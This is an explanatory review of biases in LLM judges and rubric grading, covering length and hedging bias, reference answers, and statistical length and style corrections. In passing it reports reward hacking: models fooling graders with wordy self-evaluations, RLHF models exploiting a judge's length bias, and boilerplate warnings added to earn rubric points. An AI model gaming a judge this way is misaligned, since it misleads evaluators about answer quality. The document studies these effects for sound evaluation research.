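On the 0 to 100 scale, an answer of 3,000 characters loses 7.84 points for its length. Before this adjustment, training raised KMed's score from 22.95 to 41.87, above GPT-5.6 Sol (38.59) and Claude Opus 5 (38.29). With the adjustment, the gain from training fell from 18.9 points to 6.8, and KMed scored 25.25, below Claude Opus 5 (31.97) and GPT-5.6 Sol (41.21). The differences between the adjusted and unadjusted scores imply that training lengthened KMed's average answer from about 2,600 to 4,100 characters.

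Rubric rewards may not have caused all of that growth, because NAVER also trained the model on sample answers from another model. The adjustment can't distinguish padding from useful medical detail. *MDIA* (2026), which describes another medical AI system, reports average rubric scores on HealthBench Professional of 0.47 for answers under 2,000 characters, 0.68 for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and 0.71 for 4,000 to 5,000. The system's developers attribute the shortest answers' low scores to missing content that the rubric required, some of which may matter a great deal for a medical question.

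The evidence is thinner for rubrics on instruction following. Mahmoud and colleagues cite He, Li and colleagues (2025), who saw models fool the grader by writing wordy evaluations of their own answers and proposed extra rubric items to counter this.

### Rubrics under which length earned little

Not every rubric favours long answers. In *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), a benchmark for image descriptions, the correlation between length and score was −0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.17 for Kimi K2.6. But these figures pool descriptions of different images, which can hide a relationship between length and score among descriptions of the same image. Pooling had a similar effect in Mahmoud and colleagues' data. Across all questions, answers that met more rubric items did not seem to contain more false claims, because hard questions produced both fewer met items and more errors. Only when they compared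 answers to the same question did they find that answers meeting more items tended to contain more false claims.

The exam study described earlier, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, is stronger evidence because its longer and shorter answers addressed the same questions. With both models at high reasoning effort, the one whose answers averaged 234 characters even outscored the one whose answers averaged 538, by 5.5% of full marks.

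The number of items may explain the difference. The exam rubrics had at most four criteria, which a good short answer can cover, while the training study's rubrics averaged about 26 items per question, too many for a short answer. The models in the exam study also had no training against the rubrics, so they had not learned to add text for points. This explanation is untested, but it suggests that developers should check whether a good answer of reasonable length can meet every item.

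The criteria may not explain the exam result either. On 12 of the questions, the study removed the criteria and gave the judges only the official answer. Agreement between the judges barely changed, going from 0.880 to 0.888 on a measure where 1 means they are interchangeable. The study compared the long and short writers only when the judges had the full rubrics, so it can't show whether the criteria affected length bias.

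### A criterion for well-placed certainty

A rubric with no item for tone gives the judge no explicit reason to penalize hedging, but it also gives no credit for a useful warning. A developer who wants to credit warnings without penalizing every hedge could add a criterion for well-placed certainty. An answer would earn the point if it sounds sure and is right, or sounds doubtful and is wrong. A scale could also give partial credit to a correct but hedged answer. Either way, the judge must first know whether the answer is correct.

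Take models A and B from the earlier example, which each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. A sounds certain only when it is right, while B always sounds certain. A deserves 100 points on the new criterion and B deserves 70. Now suppose the judge correctly recognises whether an answer is right with probability a, whatever its tone. On average,

A's points = 100a

B's points = 70a + 30(1 − a)

A's lead is therefore 60a − 30. It is 30 points for a perfect judge, 24 for one that is right 90% of the time, and zero for one that guesses.

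The criterion is useless if the judge relies on tone to decide what is correct. Such a judge treats confident answers as right and doubtful ones as wrong, so it rates the level of certainty as appropriate in every case and gives both models 100 points. The judge with the strongest confidence bias would therefore not penalize an overconfident model. In the Everest example, it would give the false paragraph full marks for accuracy and another point for its certainty.

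When the exam study removed the official answers as well as the criteria, agreement between the judges fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The judges still distinguished between the writers as well as before on a mathematics question and one of the civics questions, which they could solve themselves. On questions where they needed the official answer, the spread between writers shrank to about a third of what it had been. A criterion for certainty would probably be least reliable on such questions.

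None of the rubric studies above tested such a criterion. Gao and colleagues suggested taking points off for unwarranted confidence but did not try it. A judge would again need to know when confidence is unwarranted.

The closest items in existing rubrics are those for safety warnings, such as advising the reader to consult a doctor. These items carried 8.4% of the weight in the medical training rubrics and 18.6% in HealthBench. In Mahmoud and colleagues' training run, the share of these items that the model met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest increase for any kind of item. A model can earn these points by adding the same warning to every answer, correct or not.

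## Giving the judge a reference answer

A judge that doesn't know the right answer has little to judge by except presentation. A reference answer supplies the missing fact, which warnings and a general rubric don't.

### From a guess to a comparison

In a typical pointwise prompt, the judge receives the question, the reference and one answer. The prompt labels the reference as correct and includes instructions to compare the answer with it, list any mistakes and finish with a verdict. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives the reference alongside both answers. With "about 70 °C" as the reference in the Everest example, the judge can identify the long paragraph as wrong without using any physics.

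An expert can write the reference, or the judge can write it before seeing any candidate's answer, so that a candidate's mistake cannot mislead the judge. A developer can also list several acceptable answers. For the question of when jelly beans became associated with Easter, EMBER lists "during the 1930s", "sometime during the 1930s" and "1930s", which are three wordings of one date. The answer under review gives "the early 20th century", which EMBER counts as correct, so the judge still has to decide whether a vaguer answer matches.

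A reference answer should reduce confidence bias because the judge can check correctness against it instead of guessing from tone. It should also reduce length bias when the longer answer is wrong, because the judge can check the conclusion however thorough the answer looks. When both answers match the reference, it gives the judge no reason to prefer either, so length or tone can still affect the choice.

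### The mathematics test of 2023

Zheng and colleagues introduced their version after seeing GPT-4 misgrade problems that it could solve. They had it judge the answers that two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, gave to ten math questions, and showed it each pair of answers in both orders. They counted a failure when GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

| Prompt | Failures in 20 verdicts |
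|---|---|
| Default | 14 |
| Solve the problem, then grade | 6 |
| Grade with a reference | 3 |

GPT-4 wrote the references itself, so it solved the problem under both of the last two prompts. With the step-by-step prompt, it could see the candidates' answers while solving the problem and often repeated their mistakes. To write the reference, it solved the problem in a separate call without seeing those answers. Any advantage over step-by-step reasoning therefore came from hiding the candidates' answers while GPT-4 solved the problem, since the reference added no information from another source.

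With only ten questions, the difference between six failures and three could easily be due to chance. The improvement over the default prompt is much larger. The test did not vary length or tone, so it shows that grading improved in general, but not that either bias decreased.

### Who writes the reference

A judge can write a correct reference answer only if it can answer the question itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters, using 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and 160 new questions on business and finance, for which experts wrote the references. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. After dropping the 13% of cases without a clear verdict, the researchers had 1,036 answers for pointwise judging and 604 pairs of one correct and one incorrect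 answer.

Five of the models then acted as judges, each taking the majority verdict of five runs. The researchers measured agreement with the human verdicts by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The table splits the pairs by whether the judge had answered the question correctly as a candidate, and gives κ for each group.

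| Judge | Judge was right: no reference | Own | Human | Judge was wrong: no reference | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

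A judge's own reference helped only on questions the judge could answer. On the others, agreement stayed the same or fell for all five judges, though most of the drops are within the margin of error. Human-written references helped on both kinds of question, especially those the judge had gotten wrong. They mattered more than the choice of judge. In pointwise grading, the small Qwen model with human references reached a κ of 0.63, while GPT-4o with its own references reached 0.52.

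The gain from human references is probably somewhat inflated, because the people who marked the answers saw the same references and were told to treat them as correct. A judge with the human reference therefore had the same answer key as the people whose verdicts it had to match.

A person does not have to write the references. Krumdick and colleagues found that human-written references lost most of their advantage over GPT-4o's when people had confirmed that GPT-4o's were correct. They therefore advise developers to have a person at least check each reference. Checking should take less work than writing everything by hand, since each new finance question took about an hour to create.

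### Hedged answers that match the reference

The most direct evidence on confidence bias comes from the pointwise question-answering part of EMBER, where every judge had the reference answer. It contains 1,000 answers from GPT-4 and 1,000 from Newbing, Microsoft's search chatbot, each in plain, boosted and hedged versions. The table gives the judges' accuracy, in percent, on GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were correct and 156 wrong.

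| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, boosted | Correct, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 46.8 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 67.9 | 76.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 85.3 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 88.6 |

Hedging made GPT-4o reject about 160 more correct answers and Llama-3-8B about 400 more. Both judges also rejected more of the wrong answers, so hedging made them more likely to mark an answer incorrect whether or not it was right. On a benchmark scored by GPT-4o, GPT-4's score would fall from 81% to 64% after hedging, although its true accuracy was 84.4% in both cases.

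A reference establishes the facts, but not whether a hedged response counts as an answer. As suggested earlier for step-by-step reasoning, a judge may take the hedge literally and treat the response as a refusal to answer, even when it contains the right fact. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* did not test this explanation, but the results fit it. Hedging lowered GPT-4o's score by 19 points here and by only 5 in EMBER's pairwise part, where it could not reject both answers.

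GPT-4-turbo's judgments barely changed, and if anything it became more lenient towards hedged answers, both correct and wrong, so grading against a reference doesn't always produce the penalty. The penalty also depends on the answers. When Newbing's correct answers were hedged, GPT-4o lost 6.6 points and Llama-3-8B lost 25.8, and the study doesn't explain why these losses were smaller. The researchers didn't run the same test without references, so EMBER shows that a reference is not enough to remove confidence bias, but not how much it helps.

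Newer judges may do better, but good results in pairwise tests are weak evidence of that. GPT-4o looked robust in EMBER's pairwise part despite the 19-point loss. A developer can check a current judge by adding hedges to answers that match the reference and counting how many verdicts change.

A developer could also add the missing rule to the prompt, for instance that an answer is correct if it commits to the right fact, even if it sounds unsure. EMBER did not test such a rule, and its vaguer one-line warning did not help on correct answers.

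### When the reference is wrong

GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's references for mathematics and reasoning. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 references and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One problem is to find the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). A dropped minus sign in the reference led to an area of zero and the false conclusion that the three points lie on a line. The area is 3, so a judge that relied on the reference would reject every correct answer to this problem.

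Suppose a judge always follows the reference. Let a be a model's true accuracy, e the share of questions with a wrong reference, and s the share of those questions on which the model makes the same mistake as the reference. If the model is equally accurate on both kinds of question, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + s × e

With a = 80% and e = 30%, a model that never shares the reference's mistakes scores 56%. An equally accurate model with s = 20% scores 62%. Wrong references therefore lower scores and favour models that make the same mistakes as whoever wrote them. This may help explain why judges were even more lenient towards their own answers with their own references than without a reference.

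Krumdick and colleagues gave judges deliberately wrong references, and the judges rejected many correct answers. References from unrelated questions did not have this effect, so a nearly correct reference can do more harm than a useless one.

Newer judges have the same weakness. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compared marks from five current models with human marks on school and textbook questions. Providing the official solution made all five more accurate. GPT-5.2's average error fell from 13.1% of the available marks to 8.3%, and Claude's from 12.0% to 6.5%. With a deliberately false solution, all five were less accurate than with no solution, and some correct answers received almost no marks. The false solution affected the rankings less than the marks, with Gemini's rank correlation with the human marks falling from 0.845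 without a solution to 0.744.

But judges don't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with different ones and checked whether judges graded by the replacements. Judges tended to ignore a replacement that contradicted what they had learned in training. When the replacement matched what they had learned, they were about as accurate as with the original reference.

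The two results may differ because of the task, though this is a guess. A model may have a stored answer to a factual question that conflicts with the reference, whereas it has to work through a physics problem before it can find a fault in the solution. A judge's readiness to overrule the reference offers some protection when the reference is wrong, and Krumdick and colleagues saw a few cases where a judge identified the error and graded correctly. But if the judge's own answer is wrong, it may overrule a correct reference. A judge that has learned that water boils at 100 °C everywhere might reject "about 70 °C" even when it is given the reference.

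### Correct answers missing from the reference

A correct reference can still lead to wrong verdicts if it leaves out other correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) counted the errors judges made when comparing 624 answers with references. The judges wrongly accepted five answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

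The same study examined 26 answers from EVOUNA, a collection of model answers labeled for correctness. All 26 were labeled incorrect based on the references, but the researchers' annotators found them factually correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. A developer could combine the two methods by accepting answers that match the reference and checking the rest against independent sources.

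EMBER took its question-answering data from EVOUNA, so some of the answers it labels incorrect may be right. One of its published examples asks who plays Drew's boyfriend on the television series *The Night Shift*. The only reference answer is "Rick", the character's name. The answer being judged names both the character, Rick Lincoln, and the actor, Luke Macfarlane, yet EMBER labels it incorrect.

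### The length and style of the reference

A reference might also create a new form of length bias. A short correct answer can look incomplete next to a detailed reference paragraph, and a judge may treat useful detail in a longer answer as unsupported if the reference is only one line. The judge could also give an answer undeserved credit because its wording resembles the reference.

There is only indirect evidence on whether judges favour answers that resemble the reference in length or wording. Krumdick and colleagues compared human-written references with verified GPT-4o references and inferred that correctness matters more than style. But they compared overall agreement and did not check for this preference.

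Such a pull would probably show in how a judge separates correct answers from incomplete ones. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) had people and models grade 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect, and the models also saw a reference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human grade on 68.7% of the answers, and on 83.9% when "correct" and "incomplete" counted as the same grade. About half of the disagreements were therefore over completeness. The figures don't show whether Claude was stricter or more lenient than the people, or whether the length of the reference influenced it.

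One precaution is to mark which parts of the reference an answer must contain. For the Everest question, the temperature might be essential and the explanation of air pressure optional. Krumdick and colleagues similarly told their human annotators that when an answer lacked something in the reference, they should decide whether the missing part was crucial and lean towards "correct" if unsure.

### Questions without a single right answer

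References work best when a question has one correct answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested them on two tasks that differ in this respect. In the first, the judge had to detect false answers in 500 pairs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and on false answers, was 0.645 without help, 0.852 with background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference. Part of the gap between the reference and background knowledge is automatic, because the correct answers under review repeated the reference. The gap was much smaller on false answers alone, which are a fairer comparison. The judge detected 88.2% of them with the reference and 85.0% with background knowledge.

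The other task was to find errors in 310 summaries. A text has many good summaries, so the reference was only one acceptable version, and the judge did no better with it than with no evidence. The study concludes that a reference does harm when it is one of many acceptable answers, but its evidence for harm is weaker than this suggests. The judge flagged more error-free sentences with the reference, though under one of the two scoring methods the increase could have been chance.

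Many requests to chat models are open-ended in this way. Zheng and colleagues note that most questions in MT-Bench and in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, have no reference answer. A travel post about Hawaii can be good in many ways, and advice on whether to accept a job depends on what the person wants. A developer could still give the judge facts that any good answer must respect, such as the notice period in the person's contract. Those facts would help the judge catch errors, but it would have to assess the rest of the advice without a reference, so length and tone could still sway it.

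## Correcting scores for length after the judging

When a question has no reference answer, a developer can leave the judge's verdicts as they are and correct the scores calculated from them. The usual method estimates how much length contributed to a set of verdicts and subtracts that amount. Anyone who has the verdicts and the answers can apply it, even years later, without a new prompt or access to the judge model.

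### The win rate at equal length

The best-known correction, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), estimates what a model's AlpacaEval win rate would be if its answers were as long as the opponent's. GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the fixed opponent. For each of the 805 instructions, the judge gives a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the ordinary win rate is the average of these probabilities.

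The researchers model each probability with logistic regression, which adds up several influences on a scale of log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), so 50% corresponds to 0, higher probabilities to positive numbers and lower ones to negative numbers. For model m, opponent b and instruction x, the formula is

P(m beats b) = σ(quality + length + difficulty)

where σ is the logistic function and

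quality = θ(m) − θ(b)

length = φ × tanh(length difference ÷ standard deviation of the length differences)

difficulty = (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) × γ(x)

The quality term is the same for every instruction. In the length term, φ measures how strongly the verdicts follow length for this model and opponent. Tanh flattens out, so a length difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as just under 1. Very long answers therefore gain little from being even longer. In the difficulty term, γ(x) describes how hard the instruction is for the opponent, and the ψ values let this difficulty affect some models more than others.

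Dubois and colleagues first estimate γ(x) from all the models together. They then fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change the existing scores. They can estimate φ because a model's answers are longer than the opponent's on some instructions and shorter on others. If the model wins more often on instructions where its answers are longer, and difficulty does not account for this, they attribute the difference to length.

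The last step sets the length term to zero and averages the new predictions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of σ(quality + difficulty)

Suppose the three terms add up to log-odds of 0.30 on one instruction, which gives the evaluated model a 57% chance of winning. Suppose also that its answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's and that φ is 0.6. The length term is then 0.6 × tanh(1) = 0.46. Removing it lowers the log-odds to 0.30 − 0.46 = −0.16 and the chance of winning to 46%.

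The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the model and its opponent turns a score of 46% into 54%. Dividing the win rate by the length of the answers would not preserve these properties.

### What changed on AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily a model could raise its score by writing more. They asked several models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates in percent.

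| Model | Ordinary, concise | Ordinary, detailed | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |

The researchers report that the correction cut the relative spread of the win rates from 25% to 10%. But it worked much better for some models than for others. It removed nearly all of the difference for Mixtral, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 still gained 12.2 points when asked for detail, compared with 13.8 before. GPT-4's relative gap did shrink, since its detailed answers used to win 2.5 times as often as its concise ones and now win 1.6 times as often. Some of the remaining difference may be fair, because a model told to be concise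 can leave out something the reader needs.

The ranking moved closer to the one from Chatbot Arena, where people vote. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings (1 means the same order) rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for this gain is weaker than it looks, with a p-value of 0.07. Arena's voters may like long answers too, so a closer match doesn't prove that the length bias is gone, but it does suggest that GPT-4 Turbo favored long answers more than the voters did.

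Models with short answers gained most from the correction. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A version of Mistral tuned on preference data, with answers averaging 2,616 characters, fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues note that open models trained with RLHF lost the most places, which is consistent with such models having learned to exploit the judge's length bias.

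### When the extra length is useful

The correction treats any part of a score that varies with length as bias. If a model writes more because it has more to say, the correction removes credit the model earned.

Suppose a judge has no length bias and a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them, the model adds a useful point that the opponent missed, which makes its answer longer, and it wins 70% of these comparisons. On the other 50, the answers are equally long and equally good, and it wins 50%. Its true win rate is 60%. But because the model wins more often when its answer is longer, the regression attributes the whole difference to length. Setting the length term to zero lowers the model's score to 50%, which removes the credit it earned for the useful points.

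Now suppose that the extra text is padding and the judge mistakenly favors the longer answer in the same proportion of cases. The verdicts and lengths are the same as before, so the regression again gives 50%, which is now correct. More data of this kind cannot distinguish the two cases, because they differ in the content of the answers and the regression takes only their length into account.

Dubois and colleagues openly describe equal length as a simplifying assumption about what the user wants to compare, and they treat length as an unwanted step between the model and the verdict. This is reasonable when the extra length is padding, but harder to accept when the extra sentence in a medical answer names a dangerous drug interaction.

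### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues, who split perceived quality into desirability and information mass, object to the correction for a related reason. They argue that length affects the verdict mainly through information mass, so an evaluation should hold length constant instead of adjusting for it later. Desirability and information mass can then still affect the verdict, but a model can't gain information mass just by writing more than its opponent.

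Their version of the benchmark, AdapAlpaca, replaces the fixed opponent answer to each instruction with five answers written by GPT-4, one in each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge then compares the evaluated model's answer with the opponent answer from the same range. A 150-word answer, for example, is no longer compared with one of the original GPT-4 answers, which average 364 words.

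The researchers used this to check how much of the benefit of DPO (direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers) comes from length. DPO lengthened the answers of the 70-billion-parameter TÜLU 2 model from 184 to 267 words. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 on AdapAlpaca, so most of the gain remained. For the smallest version of the model, the gain fell from 4.7 points to 3.2.

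Hu and colleagues also had 25 people from the tech industry compare answers, and these comparisons can be used to test the length-controlled win rate. Each model's last row in the table uses the rich-detail prompt described earlier. All figures are win rates in percent.

| Answers | People, original opponent | Judge, ordinary | Judge, length-controlled | People, opponent of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
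| GPT-4, concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4, rich-detail prompt | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7 | 11.1 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1 | 50.8 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, rich-detail prompt | 53.5 | 56.5 | 42.6 | 51.6 |

The researchers conclude that the correction is unreliable because the ordinary win rates are much closer to the human ones than the length-controlled rates are. This test isn't quite fair, because the people in the first column were comparing answers of unequal length and may have favoured longer ones themselves, while the length-controlled rate is meant to show what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

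The last two columns are a better comparison, and they suggest that the correction goes too far. In every row, the length-controlled win rate is too high for concise answers and too low for detailed ones, and the same holds for a third model, Qwen1.5 72B. People still preferred GPT-4's rich-detail answers 58.9% of the time when comparing them with others of similar length, but the correction had reduced that advantage to nothing.

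Even this comparison is imperfect. The length-controlled rate estimates how the model would do if it wrote as much as the opponent, whereas AdapAlpaca measures how it does when the opponent writes about as much as the model. The length ranges are also wide, so a 50-word answer can be compared with a 190-word one. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4 may write worse when it has to hit a word count. Still, the judge's and the people's win rates on AdapAlpaca were within 1.2 points of each other for all three models and all three prompts.

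In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues showed where the regression is least reliable by comparing GPT-4's answers from each of the five ranges with its original answers.

| Average length in words | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

The correction works well up to about 700 words, reducing a range of 50 points to about 10. At 913 words, however, it lowers a model's win rate from two thirds to just over one third. Almost none of the answers at this length are as short as the opponent's, so the regression has to predict the result at equal length based on almost no such comparisons. This is a more likely cause of the drop than a real decline in quality, since the uncorrected win rate falls by only four points.

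Length matching avoids this guesswork because it uses real comparisons. But a developer has to generate new opponent answers in several lengths and pay for new verdicts, so length matching can't correct old results.

### How a developer can game the correction

A correction that discounts losses on short answers gives developers a reason to shorten bad answers. Dubois and colleagues tried this with answers from GPT-4. They cut almost all of them to a few characters and left whole only those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The truncated answers lost, but the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that, at equal length, the model would do as well as it did on the few intact answers.

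The ordinary win rate of this damaged set was 3.7%, and the length-controlled one was 25.9%. To counter the trick, the researchers added a penalty for large values of φ, so that the regression attributes as much as possible to quality before attributing anything to length. The penalty reduced the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary one. They report that it made no noticeable difference to models whose outputs had not been manipulated.

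They also compared their method with two simpler ones. The length-balanced win rate averages the model's win rate on questions where its answer is longer than the opponent's and its win rate on questions where its answer is shorter. The length-normalised win rate divides the ordinary win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Relative spread across concise, standard and detailed prompts | Points gained by truncating |
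|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced win rate is easy to exploit because a handful of answers can determine half the score. If a developer leaves ten long answers intact, which win 90% of the time, and truncates the other 795, which win 2%, the ordinary win rate is about 3% but the length-balanced rate is 46%. Length normalisation resists truncation best, though it reduces the bias itself less.

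Anyone who reads the answers can easily spot truncation. A subtler way around a length correction is to raise the score with features the correction doesn't measure, such as headings and bullet points.

### Controlling for style in a ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, widened the correction to include formatting. The verdicts there are votes by people, not by an LLM judge, but the statistics would be the same for either. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a post that first appeared as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chat model a strength β. They then add terms for style:

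P(left answer wins) = σ(β(left) − β(right) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z values are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Each γ is the weight on one of these differences. The ranking uses only the β values, so it leaves out whatever the style terms explain.

The length feature is the difference in tokens divided by the total length of both answers, so the same difference counts for more when the answers are short. A difference of 20 tokens gives 20 ÷ 1,020, or 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 20 ÷ 60, or 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

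Length mattered far more than the formatting features. With all four controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The researchers had set out to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and presentation seems to be a large part of the reason.

Unlike AlpacaEval's φ, the weight for length is the same for every model. The regression estimates it from everybody's votes, so one developer's truncated answers would barely change it, and the trick described above should gain less here. But a model whose long answers are full of useful detail gets the same deduction as one that pads. The Arena researchers acknowledge this problem and give the example of step-by-step explanations, which make an answer both longer and better. They hoped to run randomised trials in which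 they would vary length on purpose.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking, also based on human votes. Answers won 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer than the answer they were compared with, and 20% when they were 2,000 tokens shorter. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

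Showdown also controls for loading time, because users preferred answers that took longer to appear. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but adds that some factor it didn't measure could be responsible. Reasoning is an obvious candidate, since models that reason before answering are slower and sometimes give better answers. Controlling for loading time moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. If reasoning had improved its answers, some of that drop was undeserved, just as a length correction can penalize useful detail.

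Arena still uses style control in 2026. Its *FAQ* states that the ranking model includes additional features for this purpose. When a user reported on Hugging Face that Gemini Flash 3.5 was missing from the published data (andreferretti, in *Text style control is out of sync*), an Arena staff member updated the table. Anyone can rerun the calculation, since LMArena's *Arena-Rank* provides the code and an example of the style-controlled leaderboard. Arena also releases part of its data, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026. The evidence for AlpacaEval and Showdown dates from 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't show what those leaderboards do now.

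### Averages and single verdicts

All of these methods correct a score based on hundreds or thousands of comparisons. Correcting a single verdict is harder. In the worked example, the correction lowered the longer answer's chance of winning from 57% to 46%, so over 100 such comparisons the longer answers should have about 11 fewer wins. The regression estimates that number but doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong. If a developer picked the answer with the higher corrected probability each time, the shorter answer would win all 100 comparisons, although it should win only 54.

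Correcting a single verdict for length also requires a measure of how close the decision was. Reward models' scores provide this margin, as do the probabilities that some judges report, but a judge that returns only a letter provides no margin to adjust.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct such scores with a simple idea. They assume that a score is the sum of the answer's true value and a bonus that depends only on its length. To estimate the bonus, they look at what the reward model gives to other answers of about the same length. The corrected difference between two answers is

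corrected margin = (score 1 − score 2) − (typical score at length 1 − typical score at length 2)

Suppose a reward model gives 2.6 to an answer of 2,000 characters and 2.0 to one of 500. If answers near those lengths typically score 2.4 and 1.5, the corrected margin is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. The short answer now wins because it scored 0.5 above the typical score for its length, compared with 0.2 for the long one.

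A plain average of nearby scores depends a good deal on what counts as nearby. The researchers therefore prefer locally weighted regression, which fits a short line around each length, giving close neighbours more weight and outliers less. The resulting curve allows the bonus to grow quickly for short answers and level off for long ones. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

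The method assumes, as Huang and colleagues state, that true quality is on average unrelated to length. When longer answers really are better, the curve includes that advantage, so subtracting the curve removes credit they earned. The length-controlled win rate has the same problem.

On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a known better answer, 33 reward models gained an average of 3.11 points from a version of the correction that first deducts a fixed amount per character and then applies the local regression. Four of the models got worse, by about one point at most. Each pair tests a single verdict, so the correction can help with single verdicts too, at least when the scores are numerical and the benchmark contains many pairs in which length misleads. The correction reversed few verdicts for models that had little length bias to begin with.

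The researchers then used the corrected scores to choose training examples for two chat models. The length-controlled win rate rose by about 9.5 points for one and 7 for the other, compared with training on the original scores. That test is partly circular, because both the training signal and the final measure discount length. The results on eight other benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics and general knowledge, are more convincing. Training lowered these results, but it lowered them less when it used the corrected scores. A fixed deduction per character reduced the damage about as much.

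### Why one coefficient cannot serve every judge

Judges differ in how much they favour length, and some prefer short answers. A deduction for length that corrects one judge's scores can therefore make another's worse.

Suppose two judges compare pairs of equally good answers, one long and one short. The first judge adds 0.46 to the log-odds of the long answer and so picks it 61% of the time, while the second subtracts 0.46 and picks it 39% of the time. A correction of −0.46 brings the first judge to 50% but lowers the second to 28%. If a developer pools both judges' verdicts and fits a single coefficient, the two biases cancel and the coefficient is zero, so the correction leaves both judges as biased as before.

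Huang and colleagues deducted 0.001 points per character from the scores of every reward model. On average, this only reduced the strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.21, whereas local regression reduced it to 0.02. For some models that strongly favoured length, the deduction was too small to reverse any verdicts because their scores were on a larger scale. Others ended up preferring short answers.

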